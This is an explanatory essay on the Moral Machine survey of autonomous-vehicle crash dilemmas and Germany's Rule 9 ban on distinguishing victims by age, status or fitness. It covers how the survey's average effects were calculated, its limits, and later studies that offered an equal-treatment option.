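# Sparing People by Status, Age or Fitness: Survey Preferences and Anti-Discrimination Rules

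## The survey, the rule and the terms of the dispute

If an automated car's brakes fail and it must hit either an executive or a homeless person, may its software take their social status into account? *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) found that respondents to its worldwide online survey preferred, on average, to spare the executive. Rule 9 in the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) prohibits any distinction by personal features in such an accident.

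Respondents also tended to spare the young over the old and the fit over the overweight, but Rule 9 forbids choosing on either basis. German law adopted the ban in 2021, so it now affects which vehicles may use the road in Germany.

The survey result describes what people chose, and the ban limits what manufacturers may build, so the two do not strictly contradict each other. Whether those choices count as a reason against the ban depends partly on how one defines words such as "preference" and "discrimination", which have more than one meaning.

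### Unavoidable accidents

An unavoidable-accident dilemma is a situation in which a vehicle can no longer avoid harming someone and its course determines who is harmed. The failed brakes are essential to the example because they leave the car able only to steer. A car with working brakes will usually do best to stop, and nobody has to choose between two pedestrians. In *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the Ethics Commission, discusses a child who suddenly appears on a narrow mountain road. He says the car should brake as effectively as possible.

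The Commission defines dilemmas more widely, as situations in which a vehicle has to "decide" which of two evils to cause. That would include a choice between crushing a parked car and injuring a cyclist, where the Commission favours protecting the cyclist. The dispute over personal features arises only when someone will be hurt either way. The person at risk may be the car's occupant. In one of the Commission's examples, a car on a hillside road can either head towards children at play or go over the cliff with its occupant.

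Such situations are presumably rare, but Awad and colleagues call their frequency "extremely hard to estimate" and note that this is also true for human drivers. Drivers who die in a crash cannot report having faced a choice, and survivors may not have noticed one. Woodman (2022), in *Ethical considerations and moral implications of autonomous vehicles and unavoidable collisions*, expects some unavoidable collisions to remain even with automated vehicles, because of the other people on the road.

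Uncertainty is probably a bigger difficulty than rarity. In the survey's scenarios, the car identified every person correctly and each course led to a known set of deaths. Awad and colleagues concede that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable. A real car works from estimates. It may mistake a short adult for a child, it may swerve and still hit the person it was trying to avoid, and people may jump out of the way. The software would also have to guess social status from clothes or belongings, since a camera cannot see what someone does for a living.

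The Ethics Commission wrote in 2017 that no existing system had all the information it would need to assess an accident's impact reliably, at least not in the form that textbook cases assume. Sensors have improved since then, but any forecast of who will survive a collision is still uncertain. Woodman finds that experiments on these dilemmas often have fundamental flaws because the scenarios lack real-world validity. Krügel objects more generally that road traffic is risky and not deterministic, so a choice between two fixed outcomes leaves out the risk a car would actually have to manage.

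These are good reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the scenarios, but the question remains. A manufacturer's software has to do something when the brakes fail, even if it only keeps the car going straight. Awad and colleagues also note that cars will have to divide risk between people in the more common situations where harm is possible but not inevitable. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic, the gap it leaves determines how much of the danger falls on the cyclist. If it is wrong to steer at the homeless person in the brake-failure case, it would also seem wrong to leave a shabbily dressed cyclist less room than a well-dressed one.

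The dilemma is a small part of the ethics of automated driving. Slotkin argues in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026) that autonomous vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives each year. The Ethics Commission puts prevention first and asks manufacturers to design cars so that critical situations do not arise. Rule 9 is likely to affect very few deaths and matters mainly as a principle.

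### Personal and structural features

A personal feature is a characteristic of an individual, such as age, gender, physical condition or social status. A structural feature is a characteristic of the situation, such as how many people are at risk or whether the car must swerve.

One way to tell them apart is to imagine two people changing places while everything else stays the same. Suppose three pedestrians stand on the left and one on the right. If the person on the right changes places with someone on the left, there are still three people on the left, and a car programmed to favour the larger group will still go right. But if an executive on one side changes places with a homeless person on the other, a car programmed to favour executives will turn the other way.

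Some features are harder to classify. Crossing against a red light seems to be a structural feature, because anyone in the same spot at the same moment would also be crossing on red. But people who would rather spare the law-abiding pedestrian usually blame the other pedestrian as an individual.

The distinction matters because an engineer can write a rule about the number of casualties without knowing anything about the people involved. In the TUM interview, Lütge accepts general programming that reduces casualties because the programmers neither know nor classify the victims beforehand. He rejects any choice by age, physical condition or sex.

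### Preference, prejudice and discrimination

In surveys, a preference is a tendency to choose one outcome over another. A crowd preference is a pattern of choice that researchers find by aggregating many respondents' answers, and it may not match any single respondent's preference. A prejudice is an unfavourable judgement of people as members of a group, held without regard to evidence about the individuals.

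Respondents can give the same answer for very different reasons. One might spare the executive out of contempt for homeless people, which is prejudice. Another might suppose that the executive has children to support. Another might have no view about status and pick a side because the question requires an answer. Someone might also follow a rule unrelated to status, such as always letting the car go straight, which Awad and colleagues say their respondents could do. An overall preference for executives is therefore compatible with either a lot of prejudice among respondents or rather little.

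The two are not always easy to tell apart. The respondent who assumes that the executive has children may be relying on a stereotype without feeling any hostility, since nothing in the scenario indicates this and homeless people have families too. A preference that is free of prejudice is also not necessarily a good basis for policy. A person could hold accurate beliefs about what executives and homeless people contribute to the economy, bear no one ill will, and still be wrong to think that a car should act on those beliefs.

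"Discrimination" causes more confusion because it has a neutral meaning and a critical one. In the neutral sense, to discriminate is to draw a distinction. A car's sensors discriminate between a cyclist and a lamp post, and a car that slows near a school because it has detected children discriminates by age, to everyone's benefit. In the critical sense, to discriminate is to wrong someone by treating them worse because of a feature that does not justify the difference. A landlord who turns away a tenant because of their skin colour discriminates in this sense. A cinema that sells cheaper tickets to pensioners distinguishes by age, but few people think it wrongs younger customers.

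A car that spares executives discriminates in the neutral sense, but its critics need to show that the discrimination is unjustified. The word "discrimination" alone does not establish this. Critics have to explain why status, age or fitness does not justify putting some people in more danger than others, and the explanation may be convincing for one feature and weak for another.

### Rights constraints

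A rights constraint limits what anyone may do to a person, even when most people would prefer to cross that limit. For example, the residents of a block of flats can vote on the colour of the stairwell, but a vote would not entitle them to open a neighbour's letters, however many of them were curious and however little harm it would do.

A limit of this kind need not be absolute. Police with a court order may sometimes open private mail, but that does not permit neighbours to do so. The Ethics Commission observes that modern constitutional states adopt absolute prohibitions, which allow no weighing of consequences, only in borderline cases, such as the ban on torturing people in state custody. Someone can therefore believe that Rule 9 protects a genuine right without believing that the right is absolute.

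The idea is harder to apply to the car, because the car hits somebody whatever happens. The executive and the homeless person both have a right to life, so that right does not determine which of them the car should hit. Rule 9 needs support from a different right, roughly a right not to be hit in place of someone else because of one's age, body or position in society. The main dispute is over whether people have such a right and whether it is equally strong for each of these features.

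### Choosing, endorsing and justifying

Commentators on the Moral Machine often treat three questions as one: what people choose, what rule they would endorse, and what rule is justified.

What people choose is a matter of observation. A researcher presents the executive and the homeless person and counts the answers.

To learn what rule people would endorse, the researcher has to ask about it separately, for example by asking whether manufacturers should program cars to take social status into account. A respondent who chose to spare the executive could consistently say no, just as a teacher with a favourite pupil can still want anonymous marking. The choice applied only to one imaginary accident, but a rule would govern every car on the road and might one day apply to the respondent.

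Which rule is justified is a moral and political question that counting survey answers cannot settle, although the count may be relevant. Lütge's interviewer suggests that most drivers would probably hit the older person and spare the child. Lütge does not deny this, but replies that no human being with a moral framework makes the decision in an automated car, and that the task is to decide how to program a system for future situations. It is debatable whether this difference matters as much as Lütge thinks, but the reply rightly addresses which rule is justified.

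Awad and colleagues are also more careful than some uses of their data suggest. They write that policymakers should not necessarily follow public opinion. They consider it important largely for practical reasons, because people may refuse to buy self-driving cars, or to tolerate them on the roads, if they reject the principles behind them. A government that gives children no special protection will have to explain the decision and deal with the anger when a car kills a child. These concerns are a stronger reason to find out what the public thinks than to do what it prefers.

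Each step from one question to the next needs an argument. A commentator who reports that the public wants cars to save executives is treating choices as an endorsement, which the respondents may never have given. A commentator who adds that regulators should therefore allow it is also treating endorsement as justification. Someone confident that Rule 9 is justified may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the respondents were bigots or that their answers are worthless, but neither conclusion follows.

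### Chronology

- **June 2016:** Awad and colleagues put the Moral Machine online.
- **June 2017:** The Ethics Commission, which first met in September 2016 under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, publishes its report. acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), a notice from Germany's academy of science and engineering, gives 20 June as the date of the presentation in Berlin.
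- **October 2018:** The survey results appear in the journal *Nature*.
- **2021:** The German parliament receives the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the federal government's bill on autonomous driving, in March. The resulting statute takes effect in July.

The survey was already collecting answers when the Commission began work, but the Commission reported sixteen months before the results came out, so Rule 9 was not a response to them. Awad and colleagues knew about the rule when they wrote, and they say its ban on distinctions by age clashes with their respondents' preference for sparing the young. The explanatory memorandum to the 2021 bill ties the statutory ban to the Commission's recommendations.

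The statute has applied to few vehicles so far. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), carmakers had not introduced driverless systems in Germany in significant numbers by May 2026. The paper adds that many cities were running trials in public transport and that some German manufacturers planned to launch robotaxis within the year.

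## What the Moral Machine survey measured

The Moral Machine website had four modes, including one in which visitors could invent their own accidents. The results published in 2018 come only from Judge mode, where visitors decided how computer-generated accidents should end. Awad and colleagues call the site a "serious game", and what one can infer from the answers depends heavily on its design.

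### Thirteen dilemmas

A session consisted of 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had suddenly failed and the car could either stay on course or swerve. The visitor saw a drawing of each outcome, with skulls marking the characters who would die, and clicked on one to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" Visitors had to choose one of the two outcomes and could not answer that age or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray criticised this omission in *Life and death decisions* (2020).

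The characters came from a set of 20 types, including a baby in a pushchair, executives, athletes, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each side of a dilemma had between one and five characters. Twelve of the 13 dilemmas tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each attribute. The thirteenth was entirely random. In every dilemma the software also varied three other attributes: whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. That makes nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

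Randomisation is the main strength of this design. If elderly characters had crossed on red more often than young ones, nobody could tell whether respondents were reacting to their age or to their jaywalking. Because the software assigned the other attributes at random, a consistent difference in how often respondents spared young and old characters must come from age or something respondents associate with it.

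In the age dilemmas, the two sides also matched in number and gender. If one side had a boy, the other had a man or an elderly man in his place. This matching helps isolate the effect of age, but "the young" in the results means the younger of the two groups, which includes ordinary adults whom respondents spared instead of elderly people. Similarly, the fitness dilemmas used three levels: "large" people, ordinary adults and athletes. "The fit" could be ordinary adults facing large people, or athletes facing ordinary adults.

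Between June 2016 and December 2017, Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The worldwide estimates use 35.2 million of those decisions. Respondents were self-selected, and often presumably found the site because a friend had shared a result. At the end of each session, the site showed visitors which character they had spared most and how their choices compared with other people's, and offered to post the summary to their social network.

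### How "status" came to mean executives and homeless people

The status dilemmas were originally based on a broader attribute, which Awad and colleagues call "social value" in the supplement to their article. They put homeless people and criminals at the lowest of three levels, an ordinary man and woman in the middle, and executives, doctors and pregnant women at the top. The software always set lower-level characters against higher-level ones.

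The wider set of characters mixes social status with other considerations. Someone who spares a pregnant woman may be thinking of the unborn child, and someone who sacrifices a criminal may be thinking of guilt, neither of which has much to do with social position. For the published result, Awad and colleagues therefore compared only homeless people with male and female executives. They report that the wider set gives an effect of similar size.

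The supplement is not entirely clear about how the scenarios were filtered. A later passage describes the filter as dropping every scenario that contained a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal. Taken literally, that filter would keep some dilemmas with an ordinary adult on one side. If so, the published figure also averages over smaller differences in status, and the gap between executives and homeless people alone could be larger.

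On either reading, the label "sparing higher status" is too broad for the result. The survey included no cleaners, teachers or unemployed people with a home. It shows how respondents treated people at two extremes of status, and many respondents may associate the lower extreme with addiction or illness as much as with low rank. The result is weak evidence that they would also spare a lawyer over a bus driver.

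In a footnote, Awad and colleagues say that "social value" refers to how people widely perceive the characters, and that "We do not endorse the valuation of any humans above others". They add that they are not suggesting that vehicles should discriminate by any of the survey's classifications, which would include age and fitness as well as status.

### The average marginal component effect

The Moral Machine uses conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between options that differ in several attributes at once. Researchers usually summarise the answers with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal inference in conjoint analysis* (2014). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one attribute changes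 and the others stay fixed.

For age, the calculation goes roughly as follows. Take a group in a particular situation, such as two pedestrians crossing legally in the path of the car. Work out how often respondents spare the group when it is the younger side and how often when it is the older side, and subtract. Then do the same for every other situation and average the differences. In short:

AMCE = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older)

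The AMCE for age was 0.49. This is the difference between the probabilities of sparing the younger side and the older side, not the share of respondents who spared the young. Every age dilemma had a younger side and an older side, and respondents had to spare exactly one. If they spared the younger side with probability p, they spared the older side with probability 1 − p, so the AMCE equals p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Setting this equal to 0.49 gives p = 0.745, so respondents spared the younger side about 74.5% of the time and the older side about 25.5%.

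*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the values for all nine attributes. The last column of the table converts them in the same way.

| Favoured side | AMCE | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% to 21% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% to 24.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% to 25.5% |
| Legal crossing over jaywalking | 0.35 | 67.5% to 32.5% |
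| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% to 32.5% |
| Fitter over less fit | 0.16 | 58% to 42% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% to 44% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% to 45% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% to 47% |

Age affected respondents' choices nearly as much as the number of lives did. Status mattered as much as whether a pedestrian was breaking the law, which is surprising, since a jaywalker has at least helped create the danger. Fitness mattered much less, and respondents spared the less fit side in about two dilemmas out of five.

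The first row helps show how seriously to take the rest. Respondents chose to kill the humans and save the pets about 21% of the time. A fair number were probably clicking carelessly or for fun, though some may have thought this was right, and others may have been following a rule such as never hitting anyone who is crossing legally.

The size of an AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the researchers include. Late in the project, Awad and colleagues added a small number of scenarios with the same type of character on both sides, such as women against women, and left them out of the main results. They note that giving such scenarios equal weight would halve the effects. For age, each side has a 50% chance of survival when both are equally old. If half of all dilemmas were like this, the younger groups would survive 62.25% of the time overall (the average of 74.5% and 50%) and the older groups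 37.75%, so the AMCE would fall to 0.245 without any change in people's opinions about age.

Another of the survey's figures shows that an AMCE depends on the set of dilemmas as well as on the people who answered them. In the random dilemmas, the probability that respondents would spare a lone girl was only 0.15 higher than for a lone adult. This is far below 0.49, partly because the comparison is with an adult rather than a pensioner, and partly because the other side could contain anything from a cat to five people, which often determined whom respondents spared.

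### Averages and majorities

The AMCE combines how many people hold a preference with how much weight they give it, so the table does not show that most people favour executives over homeless people.

Suppose that 40% of respondents always spare the executive. The other 60% decide by another attribute, such as who is crossing legally, and consider status only when the two sides tie on that attribute. In a tie they spare the homeless person, and ties make up 20% of cases. In the other 80%, chance determines which side the executive is on, so this group spares the executive half the time, or in 40% of all its dilemmas. Overall, respondents spare the executive in 64% of dilemmas:

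0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 40% = 64%

The AMCE is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 in favour of executives, even though 60% of these respondents favour the homeless person when all else is equal. This happens because they let that preference decide only one dilemma in five, while the executive's supporters apply theirs every time. If the executive's supporters made up 46% of respondents instead of 40%, the AMCE would be 0.35, the figure in the actual survey.

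Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik made this criticism of the AMCE in the context of elections. Imai's slides for a conference discussion, *Conjoint Controversy* (2020), reproduce their example of five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three of the voters prefer Republicans and, within a party, prefer men. The other two prefer women and, among candidates of the same gender, prefer Democrats. So three of the five voters would choose a man over a woman of the same party. But across all six possible pairings, women get 16 of the 30 votes and men get 14, so the AMCE for being a man is −1/15. Women get more votes because all five voters choose the Republican woman over the Democratic man, three because of her party and two because of her gender.

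Imai observes that the two camps in this debate agree on what the AMCE is but disagree about whether it is useful for studying elections. Its defenders reply that it measures how much an attribute changes a candidate's average vote share, which is what many election researchers want to know. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint experiment on recruitment, reports AMCEs but cautions that they can point the opposite way from the majority's preference.

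The defence seems weaker for cars than for elections. Candidates win by collecting votes, so a measure of vote share is obviously useful, but nobody sets the rules for vehicles by adding up survey choices across millions of random accidents. A legislator interested in public opinion on status would presumably want to know how many people favour each rule, which the AMCE does not measure.

The average does give a minimum for the share of respondents who lean towards sparing the young, assuming that each respondent consistently leans one way on age, whatever the other attributes. Someone who leans towards the old will spare the young at most half the time, and only because of other attributes. Someone who leans towards the young might spare them every time. An average of 74.5% therefore requires at least 49% of respondents to lean towards the young, ignoring that some people answered more dilemmas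 than others. By the same reasoning, at least 35% must lean towards executives and at least 16% towards the fit. The true shares could be much higher.

A majority of respondents probably did not lean towards the homeless person. That would require many people who cared about status but hardly ever let it decide. The two sides in the status dilemmas were equal in number, so these people could only have given priority to the law, to whether those at risk were passengers or pedestrians, or to whether the car swerved. The last two had small average effects, but a small average can also arise when two groups with strong opposite preferences cancel each other out, for instance if some respondents always save the passengers and others always save the pedestrians. Each session contained only two dilemmas about social value, so there is too little data on most individuals to show what they would do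 with everything else equal.

### Who answered, and what they were told

Most respondents were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is self-selected and tell policymakers not to treat the responses as the final word on what a society prefers. They add that the sample may resemble the tech-savvy people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. Those buyers' preferences are relevant to a manufacturer, but a rule about whom to hit also affects people who will never own such a car. Homeless people were probably not well represented among visitors to the site.

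Awad and colleagues checked in several ways how much this matters. About 490,000 respondents gave usable answers to an optional questionnaire about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. When the sample was split by any one of these characteristics, both groups favoured the same side on all nine attributes. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women. Awad and colleagues also reweighted the US answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers.

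These checks make it unlikely that the preference for the young is just a result of having too many male graduates in the sample. They are weaker evidence about the views of elderly people. The "older" group in the age comparison was the oldest quarter of respondents, many of whom may have been middle-aged because the sample was so young. Reweighting is also limited because, as Awad and colleagues point out, it assumes that the 70-year-olds who visited the site think like those who did not.

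The game could also have influenced the answers, since someone who learned after one session that they had mostly sacrificed elderly women might have tried to compensate in the next. But the results were much the same when Awad and colleagues used only each person's first complete session. The effects were larger among respondents who had opened the written description of a dilemma than among those who relied on the pictures, so Awad and colleagues suggest that the published figures may be too low. Alternatively, people who read the description may have been more engaged to begin with.

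A harder problem is that the scenarios always identified people with certainty, so the data cannot show how quickly the preferences would weaken as identification became less certain. Respondents who spared the executive, for example, were not asked whether a car should act on a 70% chance that a person in a suit is an executive.

Paulo and colleagues offer a partial defence of such unrealistic cases. They argue that the contrast between people's responses to two similar scenarios is often what matters in a thought experiment, and that a stable contrast can be informative even if neither scenario would ever happen. This is a good reason to believe that age influenced the respondents' judgement, but a weaker reason to expect that they would accept a program that sorts real people by estimated age, since they would also have to accept its mistakes.

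### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated separate AMCEs for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar results. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
- **Eastern:** many East Asian countries, such as Japan and Taiwan, along with Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and a number of territories with French influence.

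The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also stood out for favouring women and the fit. Respondents from individualistic cultures tended to favour the young more than those from collectivist cultures did, which Awad and colleagues link to the respect for older people in collectivist cultures.

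Countries differed only in how strongly they favored the young and people of higher status. In the published plots, most countries' average marginal component effects (AMCEs) for age lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.6, so even at the lower end respondents spared the younger side about 70% of the time. The project's public website ranks 117 countries on a scale from 0 to 1. Ng and Kasneci (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that a score of 0 marks the weakest preference of any ranked country, not indifference. All 117 had a net preference for the young and for people of higher status.

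The preference for sparing higher-status people was stronger in countries with more income inequality. Across 98 countries, its rank correlation with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, was about 0.41, a moderate relationship that leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who encounter inequality every day may absorb it into their moral views, or that egalitarian norms may shape both a country's economy and its citizens' answers. In the supplement, they also raise the possibility that visitors to the site in unequal countries were disproportionately well off, in which case part of the correlation would reflect who answered rather than the views of the population as a whole.

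Their data provide some evidence against this last explanation, because respondents' income made little difference to their choices. But only people who answered the optional questionnaire reported their income, and reported income may be a poor guide to how people see their place in society. The explanation affects how much weight the status preference deserves, because if the preference comes from living with inequality, a car that followed it would add to the disadvantage that produced it. Ng and Kasneci similarly warn that the data may reflect existing power structures rather than informed consensus.

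Researchers were still reusing the data in 2026, mostly to test methods for combining conflicting preferences. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a set of moral weights to each country's answers and then treats every country as a single voter, so Luxembourg counts as much as China. Awad and colleagues had considered that option in their supplement, along with weighting countries by population or leaving respondents unweighted, and concluded that each was defensible and open to criticism. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) instead models individuals. It screens out bots and keeps only people who answered between 100 and 500 dilemmas, the equivalent of at least seven full sessions. This provides more information about each person but makes the sample even less typical. Both papers, like Ng and Kasneci's, use answers from 2016 and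 2017, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car.

### The warning about children

In Awad and colleagues' ranking of the individual characters, respondents spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most. Elderly people ranked below homeless people, and the criminal ranked below the dog.

They use the first of these findings to warn that governments that give children no special status will have to handle the "strong backlash that will inevitably occur" when a car sacrifices children in a dilemma.

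The word "inevitably" overstates the evidence. The survey recorded which outcome people clicked on, not how angry they would be about a real accident or whom they would blame. People would also have to know that the car had made a choice before they could object to it, and investigators may find it hard to establish whether the car could have hit someone else instead. Still, the prediction is plausible. The preference for the young was among the strongest in the survey and appeared in every cluster of countries, and the death of a child attracts attention even when no one could have prevented it.

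Awad and colleagues give no such warning about executives. They describe the effects for status, fitness and gender as weaker but clear, and note that those for status and gender vary considerably between countries. Their three "building blocks" for discussing machine ethics include the preference for sparing the young but not the one for sparing people of higher status. A manufacturer that followed the respondents on status might well face a backlash too if people learned that its car had killed a homeless person to save an executive.

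## What people answer when equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore social status. In 2019 the psychologists Bigman and Gray ran surveys that offered equal treatment as an answer, and most respondents chose it for status, fitness, gender and age. Later research supports the finding for status, fitness and gender, but the evidence on age is mixed.

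### Three surveys with an equality option

For the first survey, Bigman and Gray recruited about 3,000 people in the US and the UK. The samples roughly matched each country's population by age, gender and ethnicity, but included somewhat too few older people. They excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, which left 2,352 respondents.

Bigman and Gray asked each respondent eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine attribute except humans versus pets. They randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions. In the forced version, 1,129 people chose between two answers, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. In the other version, 1,223 people also had a third option, such as to "treat the lives of men and women equally".

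In the forced version, 87.7% of respondents saved women, while 97.9% chose equal treatment in the version that offered it. Each respondent saw only one version, so the results don't show anyone changing their mind, but random assignment makes the two groups comparable.

The equality option made a large difference for age too. According to figures Paulo and colleagues take from the supplement, 96.1% of the forced group saved children over elderly people. In the group that could choose equal treatment, 77.3% did so, 22.2% saved children and 0.5% saved elderly people.

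Almost everyone who still chose by age therefore chose to save the children. A forced choice seems to measure whom people would save if they had to pick, and adding an equality option measures how many want a car to favor anyone at all. Most people in both groups may have thought that a car should ignore age if possible and otherwise save the child.

The third answer in the first survey did not mention killing, so some respondents may have imagined that nobody would die. The second survey, of 843 Americans on an online panel, replaced that answer with an instruction to decide "who to kill and who to save without considering" the feature in question. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). A smaller majority (61.1%) wanted cars to ignore age, while 38.8% preferred to save the young.

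In the third survey, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on structural features, while the other's also depended on age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the first car.

The 89.9% result shows that respondents disliked the second car's rules as a package. It doesn't show what they thought of age alone, because someone who wanted cars to protect children but was appalled at the idea of favouring the rich had to accept both or reject both.

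Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want to share the road with racist cars. People may regard age differently from race, though, so the example does not show that they would reject a rule about age.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

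In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues agree that the method can affect the results, but object to the wording of the equality option. They argue that one could equally well describe it as programming the car to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. They point out that on half of the eight questions, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points between the first survey and the second, which used more neutral wording.

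The wording probably affected the answers. When the question was whether to save more people or fewer, 39.7% chose equal treatment in the first survey, compared with 17.9% under the second wording. Some people in the first survey may have meant only that all lives have equal worth, without thinking about what the car would do.

However, Bigman and Gray changed the sample as well as the wording, so the wording may not account for the whole decline. The second survey used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with an average age of about 35, instead of the broader US and UK samples. In that survey, 81.6% wanted cars to save more lives and 53.1% wanted them to spare people who obey the law, so respondents were not automatically choosing equal treatment because it sounded nicest.

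Awad and colleagues also argue, correctly, that Moral Machine respondents could have ignored age by deciding every dilemma on other grounds, and that age would have had no effect if millions of people had done this. A rough calculation shows what the results would have looked like if everyone who wants a feature ignored had ignored it.

Suppose that these people spare each side half the time, and that everyone else always decides by the feature. The AMCE then equals the share of people who favour one side minus the share who favour the other. The second survey's figures would give the following values:

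| Feature | Expected AMCE | Moral Machine AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Age | about 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Status | at most 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Fitness | at most 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Gender | at most 0.07 | 0.12 |

All four actual effects are larger than expected, and the difference is greatest for status. Many people who would tell a car to ignore status still seem to use it themselves when they have to pick a victim, though this is only suggestive because the two groups of respondents differed.

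### What visitors did with the sliders

Awad and colleagues had unpublished data of their own on this question. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors to the Moral Machine could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors could put it in the middle if they thought age should not matter. More than 99% of those who saw the page moved at least one slider, which provided data from 585,531 people.

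Visitors' slider answers mostly matched their earlier choices. They still strongly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and pedestrians who were crossing legally. For fitness and gender, which had weak effects in the dilemmas, the most common answer was equality. The only clear difference was for status, where visitors had favoured higher-status characters in the dilemmas but tended to set the slider to equality. Awad and colleagues conclude that the status choices in the dilemmas may reflect an implicit bias, and that the same people would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it.

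The sliders' starting positions complicate the comparison. The site started each slider at its estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the choices they had just made, rather than in the middle. Paulo and colleagues suggest that visitors may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. Awad and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with only the people who had moved the slider in question, and found a similar pattern. But someone who moves a slider may still stop short of the middle because of where it started.

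This makes the result for status more convincing than the result for age. Any reluctance to contradict earlier choices would have tended to hide a gap between those choices and the sliders, yet one appeared for status. For age, the same reluctance could explain some of the agreement. The middle position also had no label, so visitors who wanted cars to ignore age had to work out that they should choose it.

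The slider data also cannot show what a majority wants. Awad and colleagues report the most common position, which fewer than half of the visitors may have chosen, and the visitors were the same self-selected group as before. The two teams disagree less than their exchange suggests. They disagree about age, but both found that equality was the most common answer for fitness, gender and status.

### Lotteries and other impartial rules

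In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that people want impartiality, in the philosopher Bernard Gert's sense that certain considerations do not influence the decision. Impartiality only rules out certain reasons for a decision, so a car programmed to treat people equally needs a further rule to determine what it does. It could stay on course, choose at random or alternate between the two kinds of victim.

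These rules can have very different results. Suppose a car will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but can swerve to save either one. Always staying on course and choosing at random which one to save are both impartial, but both people die under the first rule and one survives under the second.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman tested the three rules on 102 people recruited online. Each respondent chose between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. They saw each pair three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. Every answer, including the impartial one, stated who would be killed. Respondents chose the impartial option 89.5% of the time for gender and 73.5% for status, but 41.2% for age. In the other 58.8% of the age dilemmas, they saved the child.

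This is the main evidence that a majority might want cars to take age into account, but it comes from a small sample, and the margin of error could be almost ten percentage points in either direction. The explicit wording may have reduced support for impartiality, and so may the rules used to define it. Respondents chose impartiality 76.1% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67.0% when it meant a random choice and 61.1% when it meant alternating. Someone who wants a car to ignore age could still find it absurd for the car to alternate between killing children and killing pensioners.

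Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) studied random choice in more detail in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, beginning with an experiment on German students. Participants earned an average of €8.70 in a tedious task. A "decider" then had to cancel one person's earnings, cancel two other people's earnings, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. The random draw was chosen by 34.6% of 52 deciders when the decision was hypothetical and by 46% of 50 when the money was real. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but interest in random choice did not disappear when the stakes were real.

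A separate group of 72 students rated the morality of the three decisions. Half gave their highest rating to the random draw, and 45.8% gave it to cancelling one person's earnings. Bodenschatz and colleagues take this as evidence that people choose a random draw for moral reasons and not just to avoid deciding.

They then asked Americans online about two hypothetical cases. In one, a driverless car had to kill one pedestrian or two, and 30.6% of 389 respondents wanted it to choose at random. In the other, an algorithm could send a specialist to only one of two Covid patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival and a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of 372 respondents, 51.1% wanted a random choice, 32.0% favoured the patient with the better chance of survival and 16.9% favoured the younger one.

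The hospital case is the closer match for a dispute about personal features, but it varies age and survival chances together, and its nine-year age gap is small compared with the gap between a child and a pensioner. It does suggest that many people choose a lottery when they see no clearly better outcome. Choosing between two pedestrians and one is much easier, and most respondents saved the two.

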